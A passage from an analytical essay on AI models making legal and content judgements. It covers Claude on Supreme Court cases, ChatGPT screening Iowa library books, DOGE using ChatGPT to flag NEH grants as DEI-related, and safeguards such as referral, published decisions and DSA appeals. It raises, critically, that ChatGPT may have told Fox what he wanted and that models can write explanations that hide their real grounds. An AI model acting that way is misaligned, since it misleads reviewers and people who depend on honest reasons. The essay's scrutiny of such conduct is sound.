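In one experiment, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the files from U.S. Supreme Court cases. Claude reached the Court's result in 27 of 37 cases, and Unikowsky often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. If he was right, the Court's decisions can't serve as the correct answers for measuring Claude's accuracy. Someone would have to defend another standard of good judging and show that Claude meets it.

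Human judges also publish reasons that leave out what influenced them, as the war-crimes experiment suggests, so a good opinion does not prove good reasoning. But the legal system has other safeguards, such as rules against judges deciding cases in which they have a personal interest. Testing models by changing one fact at a time is a partial substitute. This is easier than testing judges because a model can decide a thousand versions of a case without remembering the others.

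### Nineteen library books in Iowa

In 2023, Iowa required school library books to be "age-appropriate", which ruled out any description or visual depiction of a sex act. Pendharkar (2023) reports in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* that Mason City's superintendent, Pat Hamilton, said the state had given the district no guidance. His assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, said it was "simply not feasible to read every book", according to Fox News.

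Administrators began with books that are often challenged elsewhere and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content, according to School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books*. The district then asked ChatGPT about roughly 50 titles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate this, writing that it screened the entire catalogue. The question was whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act", and a "yes" meant removal (Hagy, 2023, *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why*). ChatGPT said "yes" to 19, including *Beloved*, *The Kite Runner* and *Friday Night Lights*, a non-fiction book about high school football. Hamilton checked the 19 against BookLooks, a website where parents review books.

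A "sex act" has clear examples, but it is less clear how much a passage must say to describe one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest the Bible as a borderline case, since some of its passages allude to sex. The question to ChatGPT did not say how explicit a passage had to be, so the district could not know what threshold ChatGPT applied. The question as reported also gave ChatGPT only the book's title, not its text, so some answers may have been wrong about what the book contains.

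Under the district's existing procedure for objections, a committee met within two weeks and made its recommendation within five school days. Hamilton argued that the committee couldn't help, because the district would risk breaking the law by keeping books with sex acts, whatever the committee thought of them. The law as written did leave little room for literary merit. But a committee could still have decided whether a particular passage was a "description", and reading 19 books is feasible even if reading a whole library isn't. The penalties would not apply until the following January.

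The district reversed its ban on *Friday Night Lights* after The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) ran a story about the book's author, Buzz Bissinger, who used to be a reporter at the paper. The story served as an appeal, but most authors can't count on a newspaper to cover their case.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

A federal case involved far more decisions. In April 2025, the U.S. government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that year, ran the process. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the resulting lawsuits, describes how they did it.

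NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

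ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. It described a plan to digitise books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it, but the wording of Fox's question could also explain many of the answers. The president's order had told agencies to identify grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI. Fox used the broader word "relate", and a study of an ethnic group's persecution may relate to diversity without advancing a diversity programme. The broader category may not have mattered much in the end, since DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden.

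The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations he received. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and a colleague refused. The cancellation letters went out under McDonald's name, and the version reproduced in the judgment mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government's first set of court documents did not reveal the use of AI, which came out after the judge ordered the government to produce more.

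In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. All three grounds could apply equally if people had read every description. The government had argued that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out relevant context. McMahon answered, in a passage reproduced by SDNY Blog, that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT".

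### Reporting a case as borderline

In both cases, the people asking the question insisted on a yes or no, or treated the answer as one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would rather a model explained why a case could be decided either way. For the hostel post, it might report that naming a place and a night to an angry audience points towards incitement, that the absence of any request points away from it, and that much depends on what the grandfathers did. A reviewer can then see the doubt and know which fact to look for. But the explanation takes time to read, and somebody still has to decide.

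There is limited evidence that models can tell which cases deserve this treatment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to AmbigQA and CLAMBER, which test whether models notice that a question has several meanings. A model could do well on these tests and still not recognise a post that would divide lawyers. In the German defamation study, Gemma 4 almost stopped asking for more information once its prompt included examples. Training LegalBERT on judges' votes barely brought its confidence closer to the actual split in those votes. A model can also write plausible arguments for both sides of an easy case, so the arguments alone don't show that a case is close.

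### Referring it to people

Dave Willner, who co-wrote the CoPE paper, has described a way to find borderline posts without asking the model whether it is unsure. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount, the model classifies each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the results differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy, who have the authority to decide the case and may find that the text needs clarifying.

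Referring unclear cases to people could be expensive. Suppose a model reviews a million suspicious posts a day and refers 5% of them, roughly the share that law students marked "unclear" in Luo and colleagues' first batch. If each referral takes five minutes, the platform needs more than 500 people working eight-hour days. A model sensitive to wording would refer many more posts, including easy ones.

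A fair test would have several lawyers label the same posts independently, then measure how many of the disputed posts the model refers and how many of its referrals the lawyers disagreed on. None of the German studies of section 130 did this.

The reviewer also needs enough information and the power to change the result. McDonald had neither, because he saw one-sentence explanations without knowing where they came from, and DOGE overruled him when he objected.

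### Publishing the answer

Whoever has the authority to settle a borderline case can publish the decision and the reasons for it. People then know how the rule applies, and can criticise the decision or argue that their own case is different. Iowa's education department could have published a few examples of passages that did and did not count as descriptions, instead of leaving every district to guess.

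Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest giving models such decisions as precedents and asking which one a new post resembles more, and why. The model then has to do more than count the labels of similar posts, because it must say which similarities matter. But finding a close match doesn't show that a case is easy, since a borderline post can closely resemble both a permitted example and a prohibited one.

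Writing careful decisions takes time, so a platform could publish decisions in only a small fraction of its cases. Early decisions can also fix the meaning of a term too soon. Courts reduce this risk by deciding no more than a case requires, or by declining to hear a dispute that isn't ready. A platform could likewise give its published decisions an expiry date and review them after new events. It would also have to update the examples in its prompts.

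### Reasons and appeals

With appeals, users can identify doubtful cases, so the model doesn't have to. Reviewers also have less to check than if they examined every borderline post in advance, because many users won't complain. But a post about tonight's protest may be worthless by the time the platform restores it, and a call to violence may have caused harm before anyone takes it down.

The EU's Digital Services Act combines several of these safeguards. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user which law or term of service it relied on, why the post falls under it, and whether it used automation. Users can complain to the platform for at least six months, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform may not rely on automation alone to decide these complaints. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which usually charges them little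 or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. The Act exempts most small companies from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies, but not from the duty to give reasons.

The Act doesn't require a platform to say that a case was close. A model could also write the required explanation without revealing what determined its verdict, just as ChatGPT produced a neat sentence about flap books and inclusivity. This complicates a proposal by Marlena Wisniak, who wrote the ECNL report on language models in moderation. Interviewed in Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, she said models are more promising for personalised notices and help with appeals than for removing posts, which she still considered too risky. Models are good at writing clear notices, but a notice helps a user contest a decision only if it gives the real grounds, so a person or a separate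 test needs to check that it does.

Wisniak also warned that users may not know whom to appeal to when one company runs the platform and another built the model, because neither can fully explain the decision. McMahon's answer to the government suggests a sensible rule, that whoever chose to use the model is responsible for the result. Users could then appeal to the platform, which could take up any fault in the model with its developer.

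The independent dispute bodies can't impose a binding decision on the platform. If one found the hostel post lawful, the platform could still refuse to restore it, and the resident would have to go to court for a binding decision.
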